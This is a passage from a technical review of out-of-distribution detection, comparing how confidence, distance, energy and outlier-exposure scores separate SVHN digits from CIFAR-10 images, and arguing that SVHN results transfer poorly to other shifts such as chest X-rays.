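| Score | AUROC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|
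| Confidence | 0.939 | 0.919 |
| Confidence with temperature scaling only | 0.951 | 0.920 |
| Confidence with the ODIN perturbation only | 0.968 | 0.948 |
| ODIN, both parts | 0.964 | 0.939 |
| Confidence of a deep ensemble | 0.960 | 0.951 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.984 | 0.960 |
| Mahalanobis distance with an ensemble | 0.987 | 0.967 |

The AUPR probably treats objects as the positive class. If digits were the positive class, the chance-level AUPR would be 0.722, and a detection score with an AUROC of 0.984 would normally have an AUPR above 0.984.

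ODIN's improvement comes mainly from the perturbation, which raised the AUROC by 0.029 on its own. Temperature scaling alone raised it by 0.012, and using both worked slightly worse than using the perturbation alone. With ODIN, a single network separated digits from objects about as well as an ensemble, but each image requires a gradient calculation and a second pass through the network.

The Mahalanobis distance reduced the share of object–digit pairs ranked in the wrong order from 6.1% to 1.6%. An ensemble lowered it only to 1.3%. The network's features therefore contained much more information for distinguishing digits from objects than its confidence did.

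### Nearest neighbours and leftover features

A nearest-neighbour score needs no Gaussian assumption. It stores the feature vectors of the training images and measures how far a new vector lies from the k-th closest of them. Researchers usually scale all vectors to length 1 first, so that the distance depends on their direction alone:

S(x) = −‖f/‖f‖ − f₍ₖ₎/‖f₍ₖ₎‖‖,

where f₍ₖ₎ is the k-th nearest training vector. A digit gets a low score if its mix of features differs from those of all the stored objects. It gets a high score if even a small group of unusual objects has a similar mix. Scaling also discards the feature norm, so the method can't use a digit's weak overall response. With a ResNet-18, it has to store and search 50,000 vectors of 512 numbers.

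ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, finds the directions in which the training features mainly vary and measures how much of a new image's feature vector lies outside them. It then combines the length of this leftover part with the image's logits. A digit can stand out because its logits are low, because much of its feature vector lies outside those directions, or both.

Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use a score called FOLD, which measures how sharply the energy curves as the features change. Their measure is the trace of a matrix of second derivatives. For a linear last layer it works out to

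Σₖ pₖ‖wₖ‖² − ‖Σₖ pₖwₖ‖²,

where wₖ contains the weights for class k. This is the variance of the ten weight vectors when each counts in proportion to its predicted probability. It is zero for a fully confident prediction and grows when the network divides its probability among classes with very different weights.

Park and colleagues measured a trace of 0.16 on CIFAR-10 images, 1.13 on CIFAR-100 and 1.34 on SVHN. FOLD computes the trace after dividing each feature vector by a power of its length. Dividing by the full length worked best on CIFAR-10, and it also raised the average AUROC of ordinary confidence over six OOD datasets from 0.898 to 0.920. They conclude that, on simple datasets such as CIFAR-10, very long vectors mainly add overconfidence. Feature direction may therefore be a better clue than length, at least in the last layer of this network.

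### DUQ

Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), developed by van Amersfoort and colleagues, builds distance into the classifier. It replaces the softmax with a kernel for each class,

K_c(x) = exp(−‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²)),

where e_c is the class's *centroid*, a vector of n numbers, W_c is a learned matrix and σ sets the scale. The kernel equals 1 at the centroid. It falls to 0.61 when the average squared difference per number is σ², and to 0.14 when it is 4σ². The network assigns the class with the largest kernel value, and that value is also the detection score.

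Softmax probabilities have to add up to 1, but the ten kernel values can all be near zero, which amounts to a prediction that no class fits. During training, a loss raises the kernel value for the correct class and lowers the other nine:

L = −Σ_c [y_c ln K_c + (1 − y_c) ln(1 − K_c)],

where y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. Each centroid is a moving average of the transformed features of the training images in its class.

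When DUQ is trained on CIFAR-10, the largest kernel values for CIFAR-10 images lie close to 1, while those for SVHN digits spread over the full range from 0 to 1. DUQ therefore places many digits far from every class centroid, but some still fall near one. Van Amersfoort and colleagues report that DUQ matches or improves on deep ensembles in this test with a single network and one pass per image.

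The main danger is *feature collapse*. The loss doesn't determine where the network maps unfamiliar images, so it could map a digit onto the "bird" centroid. Van Amersfoort and colleagues explain why with an example in which the label depends only on a feature x₁ and not on a second feature, x₂. A classifier can ignore x₂ without losing accuracy, but then it can't detect that the input (1, 1000) is extremely unusual. Similarly, a CIFAR-10 network might ignore the properties that distinguish digits from objects.

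To make collapse less likely, they add the penalty

λ (‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1)²

to the loss. It discourages kernel values from changing either too quickly or too slowly as the image changes. A penalty only on rapid change would still allow the network to map different images to the same features. They admit that their explanation is speculative, since the penalty doesn't control every direction in which an image can change and collapse remains mathematically possible.

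DUQ can also be hard to train. Berger and colleagues reproduced the original results with a ResNet-50, but training was unstable with their WideResNet and they couldn't get satisfactory results on digits.

### Training with outlier images

Van Amersfoort and colleagues doubted that a softmax network could learn to give uniform predictions on unfamiliar images. It would have to train on extra images and generalise from them, which they said doesn't happen in practice. Results with *outlier exposure* contradict them, at least for digits. This method trains the network on objects and on a large set of outlier images. For an object x with label y and an outlier x′, the loss is

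L = −ln p_y(x) − (λ/10) Σₖ ln pₖ(x′).

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second term, weighted by λ, is smallest when the classifier assigns the outlier a probability of 0.1 for each of the ten classes.

Liu and colleagues compared outlier exposure with a version that acts on the energy instead. As *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains, the energy version doesn't require a uniform prediction. It adds two penalties to the classification loss,

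max(0, E(x) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(x′))²,

which push the energy of objects below m_in and that of outliers above m_out. Take m_in = −23 and m_out = −5, for example. An object with an energy of −11.19 has a penalty of 139.5, and an outlier with an energy of −7.11 has one of 4.5. Both penalties disappear once the energies are on the right side of their limits.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their CIFAR-10 WideResNet for ten passes with outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images. The next table gives their results on SVHN. FPR95 is the share of digits accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of objects.

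| Training | Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects only | Confidence | 0.919 | 48.5% |
| Objects only | Energy | 0.910 | 35.6% |
| Outlier exposure | Confidence | 0.986 | 4.4% |
| Energy fine-tuning | Energy | 0.994 | 1.0% |

Training with outliers made far more difference than the choice between confidence and energy scores. The outliers came from the same collection as CIFAR-10, so the network had to learn to distinguish them from the CIFAR-10 objects mostly by content, and this ability carried over to the digits, which come from a separate dataset. Digits may not have been entirely new to the network, though, because a collection that large probably includes some street signs and printed numbers. Liu and colleagues removed only the images that also appear in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

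Zhang and colleagues used a stricter rule in their benchmark, requiring that the training outliers share no categories with the test images. They chose 597 ImageNet classes as outliers. With these, outlier exposure averaged an AUROC of 0.960 on the four far-OOD sets, which include SVHN, compared with 0.907 for confidence after ordinary training. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.1% to 94.6%.

A gain of this size is possible without outlier images. LogitNorm, which scales logit vectors to a fixed length during training, reached 0.967 on the same far-OOD sets. *AOE* (2026), a more recent form of outlier exposure, recalibrates the labels assigned to outliers and reports 0.970.

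The benefit of outlier exposure depends on how well the training outliers represent the images seen at test time. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, outlier exposure raised the average AUROC, compared with the confidence score, by 0.080 on near-OOD images but only by 0.037 on far-OOD ones. The outliers were photographs of ImageNet objects, so they resembled the near-OOD sets much more than they resembled digits or textures.

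### Large pretrained models

Pretraining on a large, varied collection also exposes a network to images beyond CIFAR-10, but without labelling any of them as outliers. Fort and colleagues' transformer reached 0.988 with confidence alone, about the same as Berger and colleagues' ensemble with the Mahalanobis distance. The transformer was pretrained on thousands of categories, so it may have learned features that aren't needed to classify CIFAR-10's ten classes of animals and vehicles. In Dietterich and Guyer's experiment, training on 80 additional classes made unfamiliar objects easier to detect, which supports this explanation.

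For a large pretrained model, "out-of-distribution" means only that the digits come from outside CIFAR-10, since similar images may have appeared in the pretraining data. A high AUROC then shows that the model distinguishes digits from the ten classes, not that it can recognise a kind of image absent from its training data. Zhang and colleagues make an exception to their usual procedure for such models because the training images are no longer limited to the in-distribution set.

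### Current results on the OpenOOD benchmark

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark applies many post-hoc scores to the same ResNet-18 networks, which makes the scores easier to compare. Park and colleagues list the benchmark's results for each dataset and add their own method. The table below gives the SVHN results, averaged over three training runs. FPR95 is the share of object images rejected when the threshold catches 95% of digit images.

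| Score | What it uses | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViM | Logits and leftover features | 0.945 | 19.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to stored features | 0.927 | 22.6% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | Distance to a class compared with distance to all objects | 0.918 | 23.5% |
| Energy | All logits | 0.918 | 35.1% |
| Largest logit | One logit | 0.917 | 35.1% |
| Temperature scaling | Confidence from rescaled logits | 0.917 | 27.0% |
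| FOLD | Curvature of the energy | 0.916 | 28.5% |
| Confidence | Largest probability | 0.915 | 25.8% |
| Mahalanobis | Distance to a class mean | 0.912 | 26.0% |
| OpenMax | Estimated probability of an unknown class | 0.898 | 25.4% |
| ReAct | Energy after capping large features | 0.891 | 50.2% |
| SHE | Similarity to a stored pattern for each class | 0.864 | 62.7% |
| ODIN | Perturbed image and temperature | 0.846 | 68.6% |
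| ASH | Energy after removing most late activations | 0.735 | 83.6% |

Only the FOLD result is new in 2026. Park and colleagues took the others from the earlier benchmark, so those results don't show whether newer networks respond differently to digits.

The scores that use features rank highest, but by a modest margin, and many elaborate methods do no better than confidence. Only ViM and nearest neighbours exceed the AUROC of 0.923 that Serrà and colleagues obtained from compressed file size alone. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of these scores do not use a difference that is easy to measure in the pixels.

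ODIN's result is surprising after its success in Berger and colleagues' experiment. In Park and colleagues' table, it had the highest AUROC of any score on MNIST's handwritten digits, at 0.953. It evidently doesn't detect all digits equally well. Zhang and colleagues tuned each method on 1,000 held-out object images and 1,000 Tiny ImageNet photographs, so the settings that worked best on those images may not suit SVHN. They did this because the original ODIN and Mahalanobis studies had used test images to choose settings.

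A simpler possible explanation for ReAct's poor result is that it removes part of the difference between objects and digits. ReAct caps unusually large features because, in some networks, these make OOD images look familiar. If digits produce mostly weak features, the cap affects objects more.

Energy can score better than confidence under one definition of FPR95 and worse under the other. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, switching from confidence to energy lowered the share of digits accepted from 48.5% to 35.6%. In the benchmark, it raised the share of objects rejected from 25.8% to 35.1%. The networks differ, but both changes could occur in a single network. Energy could exclude more digits at a lenient threshold, yet reject more objects at a strict one because a few digits have very large logits.

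A new paper can also appear to contradict the table just because it uses the other definition of FPR95. *DAVIS* (Hassan et al., 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.924 and an FPR95 of 60.4% on SVHN for a ResNet-18 with confidence as the score. The AUROC is slightly better than the benchmark's 0.915, yet the FPR95 is more than twice as high. *DAVIS* probably uses the definition in *Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author and sets the threshold to accept 95% of objects.

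Denipitiyage and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.915 and an FPR95 of 25.8% for confidence, and an FPR95 of 35.1% for the largest logit. All three match the benchmark's figures. If the figures came from the benchmark, 25.8% is the share of objects rejected, although their own definition of FPR95 implies that it is the share of digits accepted.

### Why the same score gets different results

The Mahalanobis distance was the best single-network score in Berger and colleagues' comparison, with an AUROC of 0.984. In the benchmark, which differs from their experiment in several ways, it reached 0.912 and did no better than confidence.

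| | Berger and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues' benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Network | WideResNet 28-10 | ResNet-18 |
| Training | Up to 200 passes, 45,000 objects | 100 passes, 50,000 objects |
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 95.1% |
| Features used | 40,960 activations | 512 averaged channels |
| Test objects | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Confidence, AUROC | 0.939 | 0.915 |
| Mahalanobis, AUROC | 0.984 | 0.912 |

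The WideResNet also did better with plain confidence, by 0.024, so part of its 0.072 lead with the Mahalanobis distance probably comes from the network. Accuracy can't explain the lead because the two networks are almost equally accurate. The network's general advantage doesn't fully explain it either, because the lead is three times as large with the Mahalanobis distance as with confidence.

The choice of feature layer is a more likely cause of the rest. Berger and colleagues used a layer with 640 channels at 8 × 8 positions, before any averaging. The benchmark used the final feature vector, which keeps only the average of each channel and so loses information about where the channel responded and how concentrated the response was. Yu and colleagues also measured strong differences between digits and objects in feature maps before the last layer.

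Hassan, Ngo and colleagues provide further evidence that averaging discards useful information. Their method, Catalyst, multiplies the negative energy by a sum over the channels of the last feature map, with unusually large values capped. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, summing each channel's average reduced the mean FPR95 over six OOD datasets, including SVHN, from 35.5% to 24.9%. Summing each channel's maximum, which is available only before averaging, reduced it to 16.6%.

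Using more activations makes the covariance matrix harder to estimate. A full matrix for 40,960 features has about 1.7 billion entries, and Berger and colleagues had only 45,000 training images to estimate it from. Combining several layers doesn't always help. In the benchmark, a Mahalanobis score that did so averaged 0.739 on the far-OOD sets, compared with 0.897 for the last layer alone. Computing the distance at several layers of the same network, before and after averaging, would separate the effect of the layer from that of the architecture.

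Both experiments averaged three runs with different random seeds, but Mahalanobis results vary more between runs than those of most methods. In the benchmark, the Mahalanobis score's average AUROC on the far-OOD sets had a standard deviation of 0.014, compared with 0.004 for confidence and 0.001 for nearest neighbours. Chance could therefore explain a difference of 0.01 between two papers' Mahalanobis results, but probably not one of 0.072.

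**Tuning data.** Tuning probably matters less for the basic Mahalanobis score, which has little to tune once the layer is fixed, than for ODIN, whose result depends on both ε and τ. It may matter a great deal for ASH. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, ASH had an AUROC of 0.735 on SVHN. Hassan, Ngo and colleagues also used a ResNet-18, followed the original tuning instructions, and got an average of 0.960 over six datasets that include SVHN. That average requires an AUROC of at least 0.757 on SVHN, even if ASH was perfect on the other five datasets. The two networks were also trained differently, so tuning may not be the only cause of the gap.

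Researchers can remove some of this variation by testing their scores on the same trained networks. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) does this with the ResNet-18 networks released with the benchmark. Differences between scores then can't come from differences in training, but the ranking may change on another architecture.

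## What a good result on SVHN shows about other shifts

A high AUROC on SVHN is useful mainly if it predicts how well the same detector would handle other unfamiliar images, since few people will need a CIFAR-10 classifier to reject house numbers. Comparisons across many datasets suggest that it predicts this poorly, especially if the developers trained or tuned the detector on digits.

### Sixteen pairs of datasets

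In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared confidence, ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance on 16 pairs of datasets. They trained ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. The unfamiliar images came from the same three datasets and from CelebA faces, TinyImageNet, LSUN scenes and STL-10, a collection of object photographs. Of the 21 possible pairs, they left out three that match a dataset with itself and two whose classes overlap, such as CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which share nine of their ten classes.

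The table shows the number of pairs on which one score had a higher AUROC than another. For the last column, the networks were trained on only a tenth of the images in each class.

| Comparison | Full training data | A tenth of the data |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN ahead of confidence | 14 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis ahead of confidence | 14 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis ahead of ODIN | 12 of 16 | 3 of 16 |

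No score was best on every pair. With the full training data, the Mahalanobis distance looks like the best choice, but with a tenth of the data it did worse than ODIN on 13 pairs and worse than plain confidence on nine. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to the covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate from few images. Their own distance score doesn't use the matrix. It averages the squared distances to 20 stored images of each class and takes the smallest average. It beat the Mahalanobis distance on only four pairs with the full data but on ten with the reduced data, which fits their explanation.

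ODIN was at a disadvantage in this comparison. No OOD images were used for tuning, so its temperature was fixed at 1000 and its perturbation at zero, which left only temperature scaling. When both methods were tuned on each OOD dataset, the Mahalanobis distance led on 11 pairs with the full data and on six with a tenth of it, so the order still reversed.

The best ODIN settings also differed between datasets. For the CIFAR-10 network trained on all the data, the best setting on digits was a temperature of 10 with no perturbation. On faces it was a temperature of 1 with a perturbation of 0.005. A researcher who tuned ODIN on digits would therefore have turned off the perturbation, which helped on faces. Tajwar and colleagues warn that the best settings might be different for another training run.

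These counts are evidence of inconsistency, but they don't measure its size, because a lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 0.1. The pairs also overlap, because they involve only three training sets. Six of the pairs use the shrunken TinyImageNet or LSUN images that Zhang and colleagues later dropped from their benchmark because of visible artefacts.

### Why the rankings reverse

Tajwar and colleagues built two small artificial datasets to show that such reversals don't depend on details of the implementation. Each dataset contains two classes of points on a plane. On both, a linear classifier and a nearest-neighbour classifier label the familiar test points perfectly.

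In one dataset, the unfamiliar points lie far from both the familiar ones and the boundary between the classes. A linear classifier's confidence grows with distance from that boundary, so the classifier is more confident about every unfamiliar point than about any familiar one. Using low confidence to detect unfamiliar points therefore gives an AUROC of 0, while using distance to the nearest training point gives an AUROC of 1.

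In the other case, the unfamiliar points lie close to the boundary, the familiar points are widely spread, and a few stray familiar points lie near the unfamiliar ones. Confidence now scores 1, and distance scores only 0.325.

On average, CIFAR-10 classifiers are less confident on digits than on objects, and digits also have unusual features, so confidence-based and feature-based scores can both detect them. Other unfamiliar images may differ from the training data in only one of these ways. A good result on SVHN with either kind of score therefore gives little indication of which images that score would miss.

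Density models are also inconsistent across shifts. The typicality score that Bomatter and colleagues tested worked fairly well on digits but not on faces. Their own method, SITN, did well on digits, but its AUROC fell to about 0.6 on CIFAR-10 images with lowered contrast. This failure is less serious than it sounds, because lowering the contrast doesn't change what object an image shows, and a classifier may still label it correctly.

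### Chest X-rays

Berger and colleagues used SVHN in the first half of their study and CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, in the second. They trained one network to distinguish an enlarged heart from a collapsed lung and tested it on X-rays showing fractures. They trained another to distinguish lung opacity from fluid around the lungs and tested it on fractures and pneumonia. Because CheXpert images can have several labels, they excluded images that showed both a familiar and an unfamiliar condition.

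The table gives AUROCs averaged over three runs.

| Score | Enlarged heart or collapsed lung, tested on fractures | Lung opacity or fluid, tested on fractures and pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.678 | 0.458 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.696 | 0.519 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.704 | 0.445 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.580 | 0.526 |
| ODIN | 0.841 | 0.862 |

Of the single-network methods tested, the Mahalanobis distance scored highest on SVHN, at 0.984, but it scored only 0.580 on the first X-ray task, below the confidence baseline of 0.678. ODIN reached 0.841. On the second task, confidence and the deep ensemble did worse than chance, which means they usually ranked the unfamiliar conditions as more familiar than the familiar ones.

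ODIN's gain on these tasks comes from its perturbation. With two classes, confidence depends only on the difference between the two logits, so dividing both by a temperature can't change how the images rank. Temperature scaling alone therefore gave 0.678 on the first task, the same as unscaled confidence.

The Mahalanobis distance probably didn't fail mainly because the X-ray network has so many features. Berger and colleagues first suspected this cause. They had computed the distance from 401,408 activations, compared with 40,960 for CIFAR-10, but pooling the activations down to 25,088 made the result worse. In a t-SNE plot of the last layer, the two familiar conditions were poorly separated and the fractures overlapped with both, so a Gaussian around each familiar class also covers many of the unfamiliar images.

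The X-ray study differs from the CIFAR-10 study in more than the kind of shift. The images are larger, there are two classes instead of ten, and the network is deeper and narrower. The network classified only 88.8% of the familiar images correctly on the first task and 75.8% on the second. Any of these differences could have worsened the Mahalanobis distance's results. The familiar and unfamiliar X-rays also come from one collection, so a detector can't rely on the differences in texture and background that separate digits from objects.

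Whatever the cause of the reversal, a hospital that picked the single-network score that did best on SVHN would have got one of the worst for its own images. ODIN isn't always a safe choice either, since it did worse on SVHN than confidence did in the OpenOOD benchmark.

### Other networks and training classes

The ranking of scores can change with the network even when the images stay the same. Park and colleagues tested 11 existing scores on four networks trained on ImageNet. In the CIFAR-10 results they list, ASH had the lowest AUROC on digits and ViM had the highest. Among the ImageNet networks, ASH was the best of the 11 on a ResNeXt, with an average of 0.889, and the worst on a RegNet, with 0.782. ViM averaged 0.850 over the four networks, below energy (0.862) and the largest logit (0.863).

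The best settings for CIFAR-10 don't always work well on other datasets either. Dividing each feature vector by its full length was the best choice for FOLD on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class version of ImageNet, it lowered the average AUROC from 0.878 without scaling to 0.622. Park and colleagues think the vector's length contains useful detail when a task has many varied classes.

### What goes wrong when SVHN supplies the outliers

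The detectors discussed so far were mostly not trained on digits. If a researcher used SVHN as outlier data during training, the detector would become excellent at detecting SVHN images but might improve little on other shifts.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) ran this experiment in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, with a 40-layer WideResNet and CIFAR-10. One version used outlier exposure, and another had an extra output, a *binary discriminator*, that learned to tell objects from digits while the rest of the network learned the ten classes. The table compares both with an ordinary network and with a network that used outlier exposure on 80 Million Tiny Images. All values are AUROCs. The third column uses the discriminator's output as the score, and the other three use confidence.

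| Test images | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure with SVHN | Discriminator trained on SVHN | Outlier exposure with Tiny Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.919 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.878 | 0.883 | 0.552 | 0.948 |
| OpenImages photographs | 0.832 | 0.830 | 0.486 | 0.909 |
| CelebA faces | 0.794 | 0.836 | 0.651 | 0.997 |
| LSUN classrooms | 0.916 | 0.917 | 0.373 | 0.995 |
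| Smooth noise | 0.783 | 0.912 | 0.989 | 0.996 |
| Uniform noise | 0.877 | 0.913 | 0.386 | 0.995 |

Both detectors trained on SVHN separated digits from objects perfectly. The discriminator was close to useless on most other images, and well below chance on classrooms and uniform noise. On CIFAR-100, OpenImages and classrooms, outlier exposure with SVHN did about as well as ordinary training. The varied Tiny Images outliers improved the result on every test set, although CIFAR-100 was an easier test in this case because its images come from the same collection.

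The discriminator's failure follows from what it learns. An ideal discriminator estimates the probability that an image is an object,

p(object | x) = p(x | object) p(object) / [p(x | object) p(object) + p(x | digit) p(digit)].

For a digit, the CIFAR-10 density is close to zero and the SVHN density is not, so the formula gives a value close to 0. For a photograph of a classroom, both densities are close to zero and the formula barely constrains the value, so the network's output depends on whichever differences between objects and digits it happened to learn.

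Outlier exposure does better on unfamiliar images because its score also contains the classifier's own uncertainty. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that with ideal training on ten classes, its confidence is

q m + (1 − q) / 10,

where q is the discriminator's probability from the formula above and m is the confidence that an ideal classifier of objects would have. A digit with q = 0 gets a confidence of 0.1. If a classroom gets q = 1, its confidence is simply m, and the outliers have made no difference.

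The results on noise suggest that the discriminator learned, at least in part, to detect smoothness. It detected smooth noise almost perfectly but ranked uniform noise, which has more fine detail than any object, as more familiar than the objects. Hein and colleagues found a related effect in the opposite direction when they trained a network on smoothed noise. Its confidence fell on digits but not on CIFAR-100.

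Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to how easy it is to tell objects from digits. Once a network can use one reliable difference, training doesn't push it to learn others. They describe the result as a form of overfitting to one outlier dataset.

### Tuning on some digits and testing on the rest

Ray used SVHN to train only the last stage of a detector, a small network that takes the logarithm of the Mahalanobis distance, the greatest cosine similarity to a class mean, and the predictive entropy. Ray trained it to output 0.05 for objects and 0.95 for OOD images, half of them digits and half random noise. This step used 5,000 of the test digits, and the best version had an AUROC of 0.937 on the rest, which Ray says "reflects genuine generalisation".

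The split does at least prevent the detector from memorising the test images, because none of them were used for tuning.

If a detector is tuned on one part of SVHN and evaluated on another, a good result doesn't rule out that it learned what SVHN looks like. Both parts contain tightly cropped digits on plain surfaces, from the same street photographs, so a rule that recognises one part will work on the other. A random split can also put digits from the same house number in both parts. If one digit of a two-digit number is in the evaluation part, the other has about a 19% chance of being in the tuning part. Splitting by house number would remove this overlap, but all the images would still come from SVHN.

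Tuning on digits probably contributed little to Ray's SVHN result, because the version tuned only on noise did slightly better. The gap is small compared with the variation between training runs, since the average AUROC over Ray's three OOD datasets had a standard deviation of 0.009 across five seeds. The comparison still weakens Ray's argument that tuning on digits is crucial. Other researchers who tune on SVHN could include a similar noise-only version as a control.

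### How much of a gain is specific to one dataset

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how much of a detector's reported gain disappears when the test images come from a dataset that its developers didn't use. They compare two protocols:

1. Split the familiar images into halves A and B, and split each OOD dataset t into a fitting half and a test half.
2. In the *within* protocol, fit the detector on A and the fitting half of t.
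3. In the *hold-out* protocol, fit it on A and the fitting halves of every OOD dataset except t.
4. In both cases, measure the AUROC on B and the test half of t.

Ray's split resembles the within protocol. If w(t) and h(t) are the AUROCs from the within and hold-out protocols, and T is the set of OOD datasets, the *inflation* is

I = (1/|T|) Σₜ (w(t) − h(t)).

Both protocols test the detector on the same images, so the difference comes only from the OOD images used for fitting.

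Lee and Kang trained six types of network on CIFAR-100, with three seeds each, and used SVHN, CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet, MNIST, Textures and Places365 as OOD datasets. The table below gives average AUROCs in percent. The baseline compares the distance to the nearest class mean with the variance of the distances to all class means, and needs no OOD images. The next two rows combine these two quantities using one adjustable constant.

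| Detector | Within, or as usually reported | Hold-out | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no fitting | 80.84 | 80.84 | 0.0 |
| One constant, chosen on a designated validation set | 80.74 | 80.73 | 0.0 |
| One constant, chosen on the tested dataset | 82.28 | 80.75 | 1.5 |
| Linear fit on all the features | 94.51 | 74.70 | 19.8 |

The linear fit assigns a weight to each number in the feature vector. It scores 94.51 under the usual protocol, far above the baseline, but only 74.70, well below the baseline, when the tested dataset is held out. With a threshold that accepts 95% of the familiar images, it accepts 26% of the OOD images under the usual protocol and 80% when the tested dataset is held out.

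**Where the inflation comes from.** For a linear score, Lee and Kang derive the gap between the protocols from the positions of the datasets in feature space. Let Δₜ be the displacement from the average familiar image to the average image in dataset t, and θₜ the angle between Δₜ and the combined displacement of the other OOD datasets. If the familiar and unfamiliar features vary in the same way around their averages, the gap is

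‖Δₜ‖ (1 − cos θₜ),

measured in units of that variation. Suppose digits lie 3 units from the objects, at an angle of 60 degrees to the other OOD datasets. A direction fitted to digits separates them by 3 units, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.98. A direction fitted to the other datasets separates them by only 3 × cos 60° = 1.5 units, for an AUROC of 0.86.

The angle tends to be large when the detector can use which class is nearest. The AlexNet that Nayak and colleagues studied labelled more than half of the digits as cats and nearly all random noise as frogs. A detector fitted to digits on such a network could learn to flag images near the cat class, which wouldn't help it detect noise.

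Lee and Kang tested this explanation with a linear fit on the distances from each image to all the class means, reduced to 13 random combinations. In one version they kept the distances in class order, and in the other they sorted them by size, which hides which class each distance belongs to. On SVHN, the inflation was 20.0 points in class order and 5.8 points when sorted. Both versions had the same number of weights, so ordinary overfitting doesn't explain the difference. Ray's three inputs also hide which class is involved, which may be another reason tuning on digits had so little effect.

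Fitting on more kinds of OOD data reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it. In a version that used all the class distances in order, the inflation fell from 25.9 points with one other dataset to 16.8 with five.

Lee and Kang measured networks trained on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so 19.8 points isn't an estimate for the usual SVHN test, which uses networks trained on CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 network has only ten classes and usually separates them better, and either difference could change the size of the effect. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the number of classes, and Bitterwolf and colleagues' CIFAR-10 discriminator failed in much the same way.

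Choosing a single constant on a designated validation set did not measurably inflate the results. For CIFAR-100, that set was Tiny ImageNet, which was also one of the six test sets, but the other five were new to the detector. This supports the approach of Zhang and colleagues, who tune on Tiny ImageNet photographs and then test on SVHN. However, choosing the constant didn't improve on the untuned baseline.

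### The case for keeping SVHN

Tajwar and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop testing new methods on a few selected dataset pairs and look for narrower problems on which a method works consistently. That is good advice for choosing a detector to deploy, and images from the intended setting are better evidence than house numbers. SVHN still has practical advantages as a first check.

Testing on SVHN takes very little compute, since it requires no training beyond the classifier's own and most scores need only one pass over 26,032 small images. The images already have the same size and colour format as CIFAR-10's, so researchers don't risk adding artefacts by resizing them. None of the digits belongs to a CIFAR-10 class, whereas Tajwar and colleagues note that TinyImageNet contains some classes very similar to CIFAR-10's.

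The test also exposes gross overconfidence. If a network gives most digits a confidence above 0.99, its confidence is not a safe way to detect unrelated images, regardless of its results on CIFAR-100. A poor result on digits is therefore more informative about a particular network than a good one, which could come from texture or background alone.

Many papers have reported SVHN results since the late 2010s, so a new method can be compared with older ones when the measures and training conditions match. But researchers who have seen many of these results may favour methods that suit digits, even if they never tune on SVHN directly.

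The test is much less useful for ranking strong detectors. In Bitterwolf and colleagues' comparison, most of the detectors trained with Tiny Images outliers accepted 0.7% to 2.0% of SVHN digits at the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images. The same detectors accepted 24% to 30% of CIFAR-100 images, so almost all the room for improvement is on unfamiliar objects.

### What to state when reporting the test

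A reader can interpret a result on SVHN only with enough detail about the images, the network and the detector. A useful report would do the following:

- State that the network trained on CIFAR-10 and that the digits came from SVHN, name the SVHN split, and give the number of images from each dataset.
- Confirm that the digits went through CIFAR-10's normalisation and that the network was in evaluation mode.
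- Describe the architecture, the length of training, any pretraining data and the accuracy on CIFAR-10.
- Name the layer and the settings that the score uses, and the images on which the authors chose them.
- List all the OOD images used for training or tuning. If these include digits, add a result for a version that used none, and results on datasets that played no part in the fitting.
- Give the AUROC and FPR95 with their variation over several training runs, and say which group the 95% refers to.
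- Report the share of digits above a fixed confidence, such as 0.9.
- Include plain confidence from the same network and compressed file size as baselines.
- Report CIFAR-100 or another near-OOD set separately. Ray's average AUROC of 0.948, for example, combines 0.937 on digits and 0.908 on CIFAR-100 images with a perfect 1.000 on random noise.
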